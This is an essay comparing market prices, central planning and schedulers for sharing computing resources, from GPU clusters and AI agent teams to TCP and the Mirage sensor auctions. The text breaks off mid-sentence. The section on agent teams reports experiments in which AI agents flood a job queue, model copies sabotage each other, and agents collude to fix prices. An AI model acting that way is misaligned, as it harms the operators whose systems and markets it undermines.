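*Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, published by the research institute Ai2 in October 2026, describes how job priorities failed there. About 150 researchers share thousands of GPUs and at any moment want two to three times as many as there are. Under the old scheduler, each job had a priority, and each team could protect some of its jobs from preemption. Eventually every job that ran had HIGH priority, and lower-priority jobs got no GPU time. Researchers who needed GPUs at short notice for debugging held them with empty jobs. On-call engineers spent most of their ticket time negotiating to shut down protected jobs on machines with known faults.

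Ai2 first tried tighter control over who could set which priority. Then it gave important projects their own GPUs, but these sat idle whenever a project had no job ready, even while other teams waited. Under the new system, leaders and managers divide GPU time, rather than GPUs, among projects and researchers before anyone submits a job. The scheduler uses these budgets to rank jobs as they arrive, and combines them with fair shares at each level of the organisation and with time-slicing, in which jobs take turns on the hardware. Ai2 reasons that nobody can forecast demand, since it depends on how experiments turn out, but that leaders can decide in advance which research deserves the most support.

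Ai2's experience supports both sides. Priorities that users could raise without giving anything up became useless, as advocates of markets would expect, and Ai2 writes that users often know the value of their jobs better than the organisation does and may have reasons to hide it. A budget gives researchers a reason to save their hours for work that matters. But Ai2 did not adopt an auction, and several groups that ran shared clusters as markets had already abandoned the approach. Its budgets are roughly Sutherland's yen without the bidding. Even with an auction, someone would still have had to set the budgets, as at Harvard.

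### Teams of AI agents

AI agents are language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Several of the large agent teams that builders described in 2026 assigned tasks or used a shared task list, without prices. They did so even though agents can plan and negotiate, which makes them seem much better suited to trade than the simple software objects of 1988.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. A lead agent split the problem into parts and assigned them to the other 999, its helpers. The agents used a common database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work, and submitted their proofs to a shared repository, where a grader checked them. Anthropic gave the team no structure besides this hierarchy,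 so the agents had no budgets and made no bids.

Dozens of agents directed by a researcher had produced an earlier proof in 11 days, generating three times as much text. The comparison is weak evidence about coordination, because the later team had a newer model and started with 47 lemmas from the first proof.

When all of Anthropic's agents shared one machine, it ran out of memory, disk or processor time at about 100 agents, and Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its runs of that size. Schedulers and markets both exist to solve this problem, but Anthropic used neither and gave each agent its own small virtual machine. If hardware is cheap compared with the work, it can be easier to provide enough for every agent than to decide how they should share it.

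A team can also do without a lead. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, let 16 agents choose their own tasks. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, and if two agents claimed the same one, the second had to pick another. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate test failures to fix. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was a single task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler build most of the kernel, so that different agents could work on bugs in different files. It's hard to see how prices would have helped, because the agents had only one task to bid for until Carlini split it up.

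Lead agents are now an ordinary product feature. *Claude Code Swarms* (2026) describes how one in Anthropic's coding tool delegates work to several teammates. But hierarchy may not contribute much to what such teams achieve. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups had instructions to take assignments from one agent as their chief executive, others had prescribed roles, and others organised themselves. The choice of structure made little difference, and the games were bad in all three cases. The Fermat proof probably benefited more from dividing naturally into statements that a computer could check individually than from the chain of command.

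### Overhead and interests

In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had earlier proposed a digital currency, asked publicly why agoric computing had never become popular. Several of the answers cited overhead. Computing is cheap and programmers are expensive, so someone who spends weeks making a program compare prices for processor time will rarely save enough to pay for the work. An owner who wants to track resource use can have every function report what it uses, and plan from the reports.

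The cost of a single request is also hard to work out. Suppose the first request for a file costs 100 because the file has to be read from disk into memory, and the next nine cost 1 each. If the first caller pays 100, everyone has a reason to wait for someone else to go first. If all ten callers pay the average of 10.90, the first caller's bill depends on requests that nobody has made yet.

Miller and Drexler replied that overhead matters less as the trading units get larger, and AI agents support this claim. Carlini's compiler cost just under $20,000 over nearly 2,000 sessions, or about $10 a session, and recording a payment costs almost nothing by comparison. But negotiation may add much more overhead than payment. Anthropic observes that agents use about as many resources passing on context as acting on it, so an agent that explains a job to five possible bidders may use more resources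 than it would by doing the job.

A more basic objection in the discussion under Dai's question was that most software comes from places where people already cooperate, including large companies, so trade has little to add. Markets might even damage that cooperation. One participant had heard of a university that charged its departments for rooms, with the result that rooms stood empty because nobody thought them worth the rent. Another asked why the rent did not fall until somebody took them. (A fixed charge would explain it, and then the fault would lie with the charge and not with markets.)

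Advocates of markets can answer that the people who submit programs have interests, even if the programs don't. Measuring what those people use, instead of asking what they need, doesn't fully stop them from gaming the scheduler. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave users dedicated machines if they kept them busy enough, for example 80% of the time. To reach that figure, some users added loops that did nothing.

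AI agents can get in each other's way even when they are copies of the same model. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a turn 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. In another experiment, three copies of a model had instructions to rewrite the same software in three different languages. Each copy assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other, although 98% of the runs with one of the newest models, Mythos 5, ended in a truce.

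These results weaken the assumption that programs with one owner will make moderate requests. They are weaker evidence for using prices. A small charge would probably have stopped the flood of requests, but so would a limit of one request per second, which any scheduler can impose. In the second experiment, the instructions contradicted each other, and an auction could only have decided which one was followed.

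Markets among such agents would have their own problem, collusion. Anthropic also had three to eight agents compete as sellers in a pricing game. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

### One table, five callers

Dai's own explanation was monopoly. Dai's example was an object that holds a table of valuable data and looks things up for other programs. Keeping a single copy is most efficient, but the object then has no competitors and will charge too much if it sets its price to maximise profit.

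Suppose storing the table costs 8 units an hour and each lookup costs 1. Five programs each need one lookup an hour. Getting the answer another way would cost them 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units, so each will pay at most that much for a lookup.

| Price | Lookups sold per hour | Profit after storage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | −3 |

The object charges 6. Two programs then work out the answer themselves, one at a cost of 4 and the other at a cost of 2. Lookups would have cost the system only 1 each, so the system wastes 4 units an hour. A scheduler that let everyone use the table would waste nothing. Dai adds that callers would have a reason to keep private copies of past results. If a private copy costs 5 an hour, a program that would otherwise pay 6 will keep one, and the system spends 5 to avoid a cost of 1. Because programs could keep private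 copies, the object would have to cut its price, but only to 4 or just under 5.

A programmer who noticed the waste would merge the table and its callers into one economic unit. That unit would be a monopolist towards its own customers, so the programmer would want to merge it with them as well, and so on. If nothing stops this, the whole system ends up as one of Coase's firms. (Dai later made a broader argument about AI and economies of scale.)

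Competition offers limited help. A seller can earn at most 15 an hour before paying for storage, and storing two copies would cost 16, so the two could not both cover their costs. A rival could still threaten to replace the existing table, which might push the price down to 3. At that price, four buyers exactly cover the storage cost and the waste falls to 1.

The owner could instead order the object to charge 1, the cost of a lookup. All five programs would use it, but it would earn nothing towards its storage, and under the 1988 rental scheme the landlord would evict it. The owner would have to cover the 8 units of storage centrally, and so would need to know whether the table is worth that much. It is for these five programs, which together save 25 units an hour after paying for lookups. If only the last two programs needed it, it would save them 4 units an hour and cost 8 to store, but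 they would still use it, so the owner could not detect the loss from their behaviour.

This seems to be the best reply in favor of markets, and it also applies to quotas and GPU budgets. When a resource is free to use, its owner has to find out some other way what the use is worth. This is probably easy for a lookup table, since a scheduler can time how long each caller takes to compute the answer without it. Ai2's leaders have no such test for a research project, so they have to rely on their own judgement.

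## The case for prices without traders

Dai's owner could find out what a lookup is worth by asking the five callers, provided they answered honestly. The third position relies on honest reports like these. A planner announces a price for each scarce resource, every program reports how much it would use at that price, and the planner adjusts the prices until total reported use matches the supply of each resource. The prices are used only to calculate the allocation. No program keeps a balance or gains from a high price, so none is a trader.

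The strongest argument for prices without traders is that they combine the main advantages of both rival approaches. The details of each task stay inside the task, as in a market, and the planner needs no bargaining, banks or protection against monopoly. But the planner depends on honest reports from the tasks.

### Two tasks and one price

Suppose two tasks share 9 units of memory. With $x$ units, the first task is worth $6\ln x$ and the second is worth $3\ln x$, so each extra unit helps, but by less than the one before. The planner wants to maximise

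$$6\ln x_1 + 3\ln x_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1 + x_2 = 9.$$

At the best split, a little more memory must be worth the same to both tasks, because otherwise moving some from one to the other would raise the total. Extra memory is worth $6/x_1$ per unit to the first task and $3/x_2$ to the second. If $\lambda$ is the common value, then $x_1 = 6/\lambda$ and $x_2 = 3/\lambda$, and the capacity fixes $\lambda$:

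$$\frac{6}{\lambda} + \frac{3}{\lambda} = 9, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda = 1.$$

The first task gets 6 units and the second gets 3. This split has a total value of 14.05, compared with 13.54 for an equal split. $\lambda$ is the shadow price of memory, the rate at which the total value would rise as memory is added. Going from 9 units to 10 would add $9\ln(10/9)$, or about 0.95, which is slightly less than $\lambda$ because the value of extra memory falls as more is added. If the owner can buy another unit for 0.50, it is worth buying.

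A planner that has both formulas can solve this directly, and the price is a by-product. Prices are more useful when it doesn't have them. The planner can then announce a price $p$ and ask each task how much memory it would use if every unit had to be worth at least $p$. The tasks answer $6/p$ and $3/p$, and the planner applies the rule

$$\text{new price} = \text{old price} + \text{step} \times \text{excess demand},$$

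where excess demand is what the tasks ask for minus what exists, here $9/p - 9$. At a price of 1.50, the tasks ask for 4 and 2 units, which would leave 3 idle, so the planner lowers the price. At 0.75 they ask for 8 and 4, so it raises the price. The planner never needs the formulas, and a thousand more tasks would only mean a thousand more numbers to add up.

### Overshooting

Whether this procedure ever arrives at the right price depends on the step. The table starts from 1.50 each time.

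| Round | Price with step 0.1 | Price with step 0.2 | Price with step 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

To see why, write the price as $1 + e$, where $e$ is a small error. Demand is then $9/(1+e)$, or roughly $9 - 9e$, so excess demand is about $-9e$. With a step of $s$, the error after the next round is

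$$e - 9se = (1 - 9s)\,e.$$

The error shrinks only if $1 - 9s$ lies between −1 and 1, so the step must be below 2/9, or about 0.22. With a step under 1/9, the price approaches 1 from one side. Between 1/9 and 2/9, it overshoots every time, but by less and less. Above 2/9, a small error grows. With a step of 0.25, the price ends up alternating forever between 1.50 and 0.75, so a third of the memory is idle in one round and the tasks request a third more than exists in the next. With a step of 0.3, the price varies irregularly between about 0.6 and 2.5.

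The 9 in this calculation measures how strongly demand responds to the price. If the number of tasks and the amount of memory both double, the right price is still 1, but the limit on the step falls to 1/9, so a step of 0.2 no longer works. A planner can correct for size by measuring excess demand as a fraction of capacity. It still needs some idea of how sensitive the tasks are to price, which is the kind of information the procedure was supposed to make unnecessary.

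Delay makes this worse. If the planner works from reports that are one round old, it keeps raising the price after demand has fallen, so the step has to be below 1/9 for the price to stay stable. With reports ten rounds old, the limit is about 0.017. A planner with old reports can therefore be stable, but only by taking small steps, so it will take a long time to respond when conditions change.

### Crowds with old information

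Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, found similar behaviour in systems that had no planner. Their 1988 theory of "computational ecosystems" covers large numbers of programs that choose among resources and reconsider from time to time, moving to whichever seems to pay better. What a resource pays depends on how many others are using it. With two resources, let $f$ be the fraction of programs on the first one. Then

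$$\frac{df}{dt} = \alpha\,(\rho - f),$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate at which programs reconsider and $\rho$ is the probability that a program which does so judges the first resource to be better. News of the load takes time to arrive, so $\rho$ depends on what $f$ was a while ago.

When the information is fresh enough, $f$ settles down. When it is older, programs keep moving to a machine that has filled up since it was reported nearly empty, and $f$ oscillates. In some conditions the movement becomes chaotic, meaning it never repeats and a tiny difference at the start eventually grows into a large one. According to *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013), simulations by Kephart, Hogg and Huberman agreed with the equation.

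None of this requires programs to cheat or have different owners. *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* (Hogg, 1995) makes the related point that programs designed for a single overall goal can still fail to support something that benefits them all, purely because their information is limited. So for the planner's position to hold, reports must be both honest and recent compared with how quickly programs react to them.

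Hogg and Huberman (1991), in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems*, found a simple way to damp the swings. They rewarded successful strategies by increasing the number of programs that used them and reducing the number that used others. When nearly every program chooses the same machine, one that interprets the outdated information differently and goes elsewhere gets better service, so its strategy spreads. The population becomes more varied, and the system moves from chaos through a series of intermediate stages to a fixed point. *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics* describes how this stability can give way to sudden bursts of instability, then return, as programs keep switching strategies.

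Advocates of markets could reasonably claim this remedy, since it works by rewarding success. But an owner could also install a mixture of strategies by hand, and other remedies involve no rewards. Nasiff-Hadad, Yen and colleagues (2004), in *Collective Behavior of Distributed Systems in Manufacturing Environments*, stabilised the same model with a filter that smooths the signal over time. Metzler, Klein and Bar-Yam, in *Efficiency through disinformation*, studied servers that give out false load figures or turn some clients away, so that fewer clients arrive at once. Turning clients away seems safer if other parts of the system also rely on the load figures.

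### Planning boards and company divisions

The price-update rule is older than computer scheduling. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37), the economist Oskar Lange used it to answer Mises and Hayek. Under Lange's scheme, a central planning board announces prices for the means of production, and the managers of state firms treat them as fixed. Each manager must choose the cheapest combination of inputs and produce up to the point where one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The board then raises the price of any good that runs short and lowers the price of any good whose stocks pile up. Lange thought this trial and error would work at least as well as a market's, because the board would see more of the economy than any single trader.

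Thirty years later, in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange went further and suggested solving the equations on a computer, which he said would take less than a second. The idea still has followers. *The Political Economy of Complexity* (2022) describes a school of "cyber-communists" who hold that big data and machine learning now make planning workable, although they want to calculate in labour time rather than in prices that reflect scarcity.

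Two objections to Lange carry over to computers very differently. One is that managers have little reason to follow the rules, and may hide capacity or exaggerate costs to get an easier target. This has much less force where the managers are programs and the rule is part of their code. The other, which Hayek pressed, is that a board revises its prices too slowly and too coarsely to keep up with changing circumstances. A computer is far faster than a board, but the tasks inside it change faster too, and the calculation above applies to both. (A planner could also send out quantities instead of prices, a choice that the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1974.)

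Companies face a version of the same problem whenever one division supplies another. Jack Hirshleifer's *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956) works out what the internal price should be. If the product also sells on a competitive outside market, the divisions should use the market price. If it doesn't, the price should be the supplier's marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) at the output that is best for the company as a whole.

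Suppose a chip division's $q$-th chip costs $q/10$ to make and is worth $10 - q/10$ to the phone division. The company should make chips until the two are equal, which happens at 50 chips and an internal price of 5. If the chip division instead sets its price to maximise its own profit, it charges 6.67 and sells 33 chips, and the company loses a ninth of the possible gain. The same waste occurs in Dai's example, where an order to charge only the cost of a lookup would follow Hirshleifer's rule. The rule works badly when division heads earn bonuses on divisional profit, because they then have a reason to overstate their costs, but a program with no balance of its own has no such reason.

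### Congestion prices on the internet

Much of the internet's traffic runs on something close to prices without traders. TCP, the protocol that controls how fast many computers send data, gradually raises its rate until an overloaded link drops a packet, then slows down and gradually speeds up again. Kelly (2003) points out in *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control* that each flow of data has only its own record of congestion and delay. It has no information about how many other flows share a link, or even how many links are on its path.

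In Kelly's model, each link $j$ has a shadow price $\mu_j$, which rises when traffic exceeds what the link should carry at that price and falls when there is room. A flow $r$ with weight $w_r$ ends up sending at the rate

$$x_r = \frac{w_r}{\sum_{j \in r} \mu_j},$$

where the sum runs over the links that the flow crosses. A weight of $w$ corresponds to a value of $w \ln x$, so the two tasks above are a network with one link. Weights of 6 and 3 on a link of capacity 9 give a price of 1 and rates of 6 and 3.

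Prices also let flows adjust to bottlenecks on links they don't use. Suppose the flow with weight 6 now also has to cross a second link, of capacity 5, which it shares with a new flow of weight 3. The price on the new link settles at 1.50, and the price on the old one falls to 0.50. The flow that crosses both links faces a total price of 2 and drops to a rate of 3, while the new flow sends at 2. The remaining flow, which uses only the old link, increases its rate from 3 to 6. It doesn't need to know about the new bottleneck, much as Hayek's users of tin did not need to know why tin was scarce.

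The weights can be payments, but Kelly notes that among cooperative users a weight may affect shares of the network without any money changing hands, and the mathematics is the same. In *Rate control in communication networks*, Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) proved that rates adjusted in this way are stable around the best allocation for the whole network. Their proof identifies a single network-wide quantity that the adjustments keep improving. In his later paper, Kelly warns that strong reactions combined with delay can destroy this stability, as in the two-task example.

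The result also assumes that users take the price as given, which is doubtful when there are only two users and they care about what they pay. Suppose the two tasks bid money for shares of the 9 units, each gets memory in proportion to its bid, and each works out how its own bid moves the price. They then bid about 2.49 and 1.76 instead of 6 and 3, and get 5.27 and 3.73 units. Their combined value falls from 14.05 to 13.92. *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters* (Feldman, Lai and Zhang, 2005) studies this behaviour among users who spread a fixed budget over many machines. The loss in the example is small, and it disappears if the tasks simply report what they need.

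TCP only approximates the model. Kelly shows that for a given rate of packet loss, a flow's speed is inversely proportional to its round-trip time, the time it takes a packet to arrive and its acknowledgement to return. Suppose a company can put a store of popular files behind two short congested links, or behind one short congested link and one long uncongested one. If a round trip over each short link takes 10 milliseconds and a round trip over the long one takes more than about 25, users get faster downloads through the two congested links. The company will therefore choose the site that uses twice as much congested capacity. TCP is good evidence that crude price-like signals can coordinate tens of millions of machines, but much weaker evidence that they will do so in the way a planner would have wanted.

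### Lottery scheduling

Within a single computer, weights alone can set the allocation. If the two tasks hold 6 and 3 tickets in a lottery scheduler, they get about two thirds and one third of the time. A shadow price would produce the same split, but the scheduler reaches it without any rounds of adjustment. Unlike money, tickets aren't spent when a task uses them. Waldspurger (1995), in *Lottery and Stride Scheduling*, compares a ticket to a constant stream of income.

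When a program is waiting for a database to answer a request, it can lend the database its tickets, so that the database runs with the program's share of the processor. This serves the same purpose as the 1988 expense accounts, without any bills. Programs can also create new tickets. Waldspurger calls this a form of theft because it devalues everyone else's tickets, but among programs that trust each other it is a convenient way to signal that one needs more resources. In one of Waldspurger and Weihl's experiments, several copies of a numerical simulation each set their own number of tickets, with more tickets for a larger remaining error. A newly started copy took most of the processor, then a smaller share as its estimate improved.

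Currencies let users who don't trust each other issue tickets without diluting each other's shares. Suppose Alice has 3,000 base tickets and Bob has 2,000. Alice issues 200 tickets in her own currency to one task and 100 to another, so the first task's tickets are worth 2,000 base tickets and the second's are worth 1,000. Bob issues 100 tickets in his currency to a single task, and they are worth 2,000 base tickets. If Bob starts a second task and issues it another 100, each of his tasks then has tickets worth 1,000 base tickets, and Alice's tasks are unaffected.

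Waldspurger and Weihl built a prototype for the Mach 3.0 operating system, and its overhead was comparable to that of the standard scheduler. This rebuts the objection that resource accounting adds too much overhead for small time slices, at least for accounting this simple. However, a lottery can leave a program waiting a long time. In a simulation of a million time slices, two programs held 13 tickets and 1 ticket, and the program with 1 ticket once waited 135 slices for a turn. Waldspurger's later method, stride scheduling, removes the randomness. Each program has a stride inversely proportional to its tickets. The scheduler keeps a running total for each program, always runs the one with the lowest total, and then adds that program's stride to its total. Programs A, B and C, with 3, 2 and 1 tickets, have strides of 2, 3 and 6 and run in the order A, B, A, A, B, C. In the 13-to-1 case,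 the program with 1 ticket waits exactly 14 slices for each turn.

Petrou, Milford and Gibson, in *Implementing Lottery Scheduling*, tried lottery scheduling on FreeBSD, another operating system. The plain version was too slow to respond to interactive programs, so they combined it with features of FreeBSD's existing scheduler. The hybrid's throughput was within one percent of the existing scheduler's in all but one test.

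Tickets can't measure value. The split of 6 and 3 is the best one only because the tickets happen to match the two tasks' formulas. A program whose work becomes useless keeps its share until a person, or code its programmer wrote for the purpose, takes its tickets away.

### A market on a chip

A processor chip with many cores has to divide its cache (fast on-chip memory) and electrical power among them many times a second. A central program could look for the best division, but the number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the number of cores. In *XChange* (Wang and Martinez, 2015), each core instead bids for the mix of resources that would help its own program most. Each resource has a price that changes over time, and the chip divides every resource in proportion to the bids.

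Wang and Martinez simulated a 64-core chip running various mixes of programs. Compared with dividing cache and power equally, XChange raised throughput by about 21% on average and a measure of fairness by about 24%. Both gains were about double those of a leading centralised scheme, or more, and XChange also scaled better.

This is the best result so far for prices inside a system with one owner, although it comes from a simulation and compares XChange with only one central scheme. It is less clear which position the result supports. XChange has bids and budgets, and its designers call it a market, but its cores are not traders in the sense that Miller and Drexler's argument requires. Each core bids to make its program run faster, not to increase its balance, and follows a bidding rule that the chip's designers wrote. The market seems to have helped by splitting a large calculation into 64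 small ones.

Equal budgets do not always maximize the chip's throughput, because some programs gain much more from extra resources than others. Wang and Martinez's follow-up, *ReBudget* (2016), compares how much each core would gain from a little more money, cuts the budgets of those that would gain little, and runs the market again. The owner can choose how much fairness to trade for throughput, and the paper proves worst-case limits for both. The centre still intervenes, but it changes 64 budgets instead of choosing every core's share of every resource.

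Designers have since applied the approach to data centres. *Market Mechanisms for Managing Datacenters with Heterogeneous Microarchitectures* (Guevara, Lubin and Lee, 2014) describes proxies that bid for applications, using built-in information about which hardware suits which kind of program. *Amdahl's Law in the Datacenter Era* describes a market that computes each user's bids from how well the user's work can run in parallel. In both systems, the designers supply most of the knowledge that goes into a bid, so the bidding is closer to Lange's rules for managers than to bargaining.

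### Prices that nobody can avoid finding

Hayek's claim that even a single mind would need something like prices has a mathematical counterpart. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) consider agents who each privately know what every possible allocation is worth to them. They prove that any exchange of messages that always finds the allocation with the highest total value must also reveal supporting prices. At those prices, each agent likes its own part of the allocation at least as well as any alternative.

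To see why, suppose a time slice is worth 9 to one program and 6 to another, and a series of messages has established that the first program should have it. The messages may not have revealed either exact value, but they must have ruled out every case in which the second program values the slice more. So every value for the first program that still fits the messages is at least as high as every value for the second that still fits. Any number between these two sets of values, perhaps 7, is a supporting price. Anyone who has followed the messages can work out such a price, even if nobody mentioned one.

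The proof assumes that the agents report truthfully, so the need for prices has nothing to do with incentives. This supports the third position, because the theorem does not require payments, profit or competition. A planner who collects complete reports satisfies it trivially, since the reported values can serve as prices. The theorem applies only where the information is private. A planner that could read each program's value directly would need no messages, although it would still have to do the calculation.

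The theorem also does not guarantee simple prices. They may differ between agents, and they may apply to whole bundles instead of single units.

### Where one price per unit fails

The two-task example worked because each extra unit of memory was worth less than the one before and the planner could divide memory as finely as it liked. Many real jobs do not meet these conditions. Suppose a machine has 3 GPUs. Two large jobs are each worth 10 with 2 GPUs and nothing with fewer. A small job needs 1 GPU and is worth 3. The best plan runs one large job and the small one, for a total of 13.

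No single price per GPU produces this plan. The small job runs only if the price is 3 or less, but both large jobs would also run at those prices, so demand is at least 4 GPUs. Between 3 and 5, the small job drops out and the large jobs still need 4. Above 5, demand is zero, so the update rule would move the price back and forth around 5 indefinitely. Pricing bundles solves the problem. If 2 GPUs cost 10 and a single GPU costs 3, running is acceptable for the small job, and each large job does equally well running or waiting, so the planner can choose which large job to run.

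The problem is that $L$ different indivisible items can form $2^L - 1$ bundles, which is more than a billion for 30 items. Nisan and Segal prove that dividing such items perfectly between just two agents can require a price for every bundle, so no protocol avoids this in general. Even guaranteeing a better result than selling everything as a single lot requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

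These worst cases have useful exceptions. One price per item is enough if the items are substitutes in the strict sense that raising the price of one never reduces demand for another. If the items are identical, a perfect division may require communicating as many numbers as there are items, but the communication needed to get within any fixed percentage of perfection grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. GPUs in the same cluster are nearly identical, so a planner who accepts a small loss can probably use far fewer messages than in the worst case.

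Economies of scale cause a different failure. With Dai's table, a price equal to the cost of a lookup doesn't cover the cost of storage. If callers report truthfully how much the table saves them in total, a planner can add up the savings and compare the sum with the storage cost. This works for one table, but if there are 30 possible tables and some can partly replace others, each table's value depends on which others exist, and there are over a billion combinations. The planner has to search for a good one, and prices can guide that search only one table at a time.

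## What happened when shared computers were run as markets

Researchers have proposed markets for computing time since the 1960s, but *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* observed in 2005 that few of the proposals had become operational, let alone commercial. The markets that did run are informative because people with deadlines will look for weaknesses in the rules that a worked example would not reveal.

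### Spawn

In the early 1990s, researchers at Xerox in Palo Alto built Spawn, a system that sold programs time on idle office workstations (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992). Each idle machine auctioned its next time slice, usually a minute or less, by sealed bids under the second-price rule. The winning program had the machine to itself for that slice and could stay on as long as it paid the going price. If it couldn't pay, Spawn terminated it, and it could not restart.

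A large job was organised as a tree. Its user supplied money to the top at a steady rate, and each manager program divided its income among the tasks below it. The job spread to more machines when prices were low and used fewer when prices rose. Tasks in the same job didn't count as competitors in an auction, because they would otherwise have bid up each other's prices.

With minute-long time slices, a test simulation ran at about 90% of the speed it would have reached on the same machines without Spawn. Doubling their length cut the overhead from 10.3% to 7.6%. Most of the overhead came from diagnostic logging and a shared file server, not from bidding. Jobs also got machine time roughly in proportion to their funding. In a simulated network of 64 machines, three jobs with funding in the ratio 3:2:1 got time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1.

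Prices were less orderly. Waldspurger and colleagues examined a single repeated auction with three bidders, whose incomes were 1, 2 and 3 per round. The price averaged 6, the bidders' combined income, as it must if they eventually spend everything they receive, but it kept swinging between 3 and 8. The researchers proposed dropping the auction and dividing each machine's time directly in proportion to funding, which gives the intended shares at a stable price without bidding. Waldspurger's later lottery scheduler does much the same.

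In Spawn's tests, each task bid all the money it had, so the bids showed only how much funding each task received. At best, the auction could reproduce the funding ratios, which a scheduler can do by division. The tests are decent evidence that auctioning minute-long time slices is practical, but they did not examine whether bidding can reveal what work is worth.

### Mirage

Mirage had users who wanted the same machines at the same time. It allocated 148 wireless sensors in the ceiling of an Intel laboratory in Berkeley, and outside researchers could use them free of charge. *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) reports on its first four months, starting in December 2004. A user could ask, for example, for any 32 sensors for 8 hours at some time in the next two days, and state the most that the project would pay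 in virtual currency. Every hour, an auction sorted the bids by value per sensor-hour and went down the list, granting each bid that still fitted. This method doesn't always find the best combination of bids, but searching for the best one could have taken too long. Winners paid what they had bid.

Outside projects started with 1,000 units of currency and Intel's own with 2,000. The auction's revenue went back to all the projects according to fixed shares, so a project that stayed away during a rush gained at the expense of those that bid. To stop idle projects from hoarding, a tax also took 5% of savings above the starting balance every four hours, according to AuYoung and colleagues, which would halve any excess in a little over two days. It is unclear how much the tax helped. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* credits it with reducing the disparities between budgets, but Ng (2011),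 in *Online Mechanism and Virtual Currency Design for Distributed Systems*, admits that the team had not properly collected the data needed to evaluate different tax rates.

In four months, 11 projects submitted 322 bids and won 312,148 sensor-hours, about 73% of what the testbed could supply. Bids for one sensor-hour varied by a factor of more than 10,000, and prices rose exponentially before two conference deadlines. If the bids even roughly reflected what the time was worth, allocating it first come, first served would have wasted a lot of value. Nobody can say how much, because users would have submitted different requests under a different system, as AuYoung and colleagues point out.

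### How users gamed Mirage, and how the rules changed

At first, users could see each other's bids. One user often bid 1 or 2 when there were no competitors. Low bids do no harm if everybody raises them once competition appears, but most users bid once, perhaps revised the bid once, and went back to work. The auction could therefore close while someone who badly needed the sensors still had a low bid.

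A more damaging trick was to bid for shorter blocks of time. Mirage sold time up to 72 hours ahead, in blocks of up to 32 hours. Before a deadline, all 72 hours were taken, and one new hour came up for sale every hour. A bid for 32 hours couldn't win until 32 new hours had accumulated. A bid for 16 hours needed only 16, so it won first, whatever the two users had offered, and used up hours that the longer bid needed. Other users responded by asking for even less, until the winning bids were for only 2 hours, which is too short for a long experiment.

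On 29 March 2005, Mirage switched to sealed bids and extended the calendar to 104 hours, while still requiring every job to start within the next 72. When a free hour came within the 72-hour limit, the 31 hours after it were already on sale, so long and short bids became eligible at the same moment and competed on price.

Within days, a user had found another weakness. Before the deadline, almost everyone wanted all 97 sensors of the more popular type. One user split a request for all 97 into three bids:

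| Bidder | Sensors | Hours | Total bid | Bid per sensor-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 97 | 32 | 1,590 | 0.51 |
| Splitter | 40 | 4 | 130 | 0.81 |
| Splitter | 24 | 4 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Splitter | 33 | 4 | 1 | 0.01 |

Mirage granted the bid for 40 sensors first because it had the highest value per sensor-hour. That left 57 sensors, too few for the rival's bid for 97 or for any other user's bid, so they went to the two tiny bids. The user who had split the request into these three bids got all 97 sensors for 136 units, or 0.35 per sensor-hour, although the rival had offered 0.51.

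Ng and colleagues considered limiting each user to one bid at a time, charging a fee per bid and searching harder for the best combination of bids. They knew of no auction for bundles that could run quickly, find the best allocation and give users no reason to misstate their bids. According to Ng, the tricks spread among the users even though most of them knew each other.

### A market with a free alternative

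Some of the same researchers ran a second market, Bellagio, with much the same design and also with virtual currency. It sold extra processor time on PlanetLab, a network of more than 800 machines at over 400 sites that researchers used for internet experiments. PlanetLab was badly congested before deadlines, so there seemed to be demand for an auction. Bellagio opened in February 2005 and closed that summer after receiving 23 bids.

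AuYoung and colleagues attribute this mainly to the free share of each machine that every PlanetLab user already had. On a busy machine, a winning bid could roughly triple a user's share of the processor, but many experiments were short of memory or disk bandwidth instead. Bidders also had to wait up to four hours for the next auction. Even in Mirage, which held auctions hourly, 10% of bids were for work that could not wait an hour. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* describes a remedy, a "buy-it-now" price that lets users who dislike uncertainty pay extra to get resources immediately.

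Mirage's users had no free alternative, and the market was still running in February 2008.

### Google's auctions for cluster capacity

Google's engineering teams needed long-term quotas of processors, memory and disk in particular clusters. The company had been charging a fixed price for these, and some clusters were crowded while others had spare capacity. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025; written in 2009) describes six experimental auctions that Google held over several months. Teams received "budget dollars" and could buy, sell or swap quotas with each other and with the company.

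Each resource in each cluster had a reserve price, below which Google would not sell:

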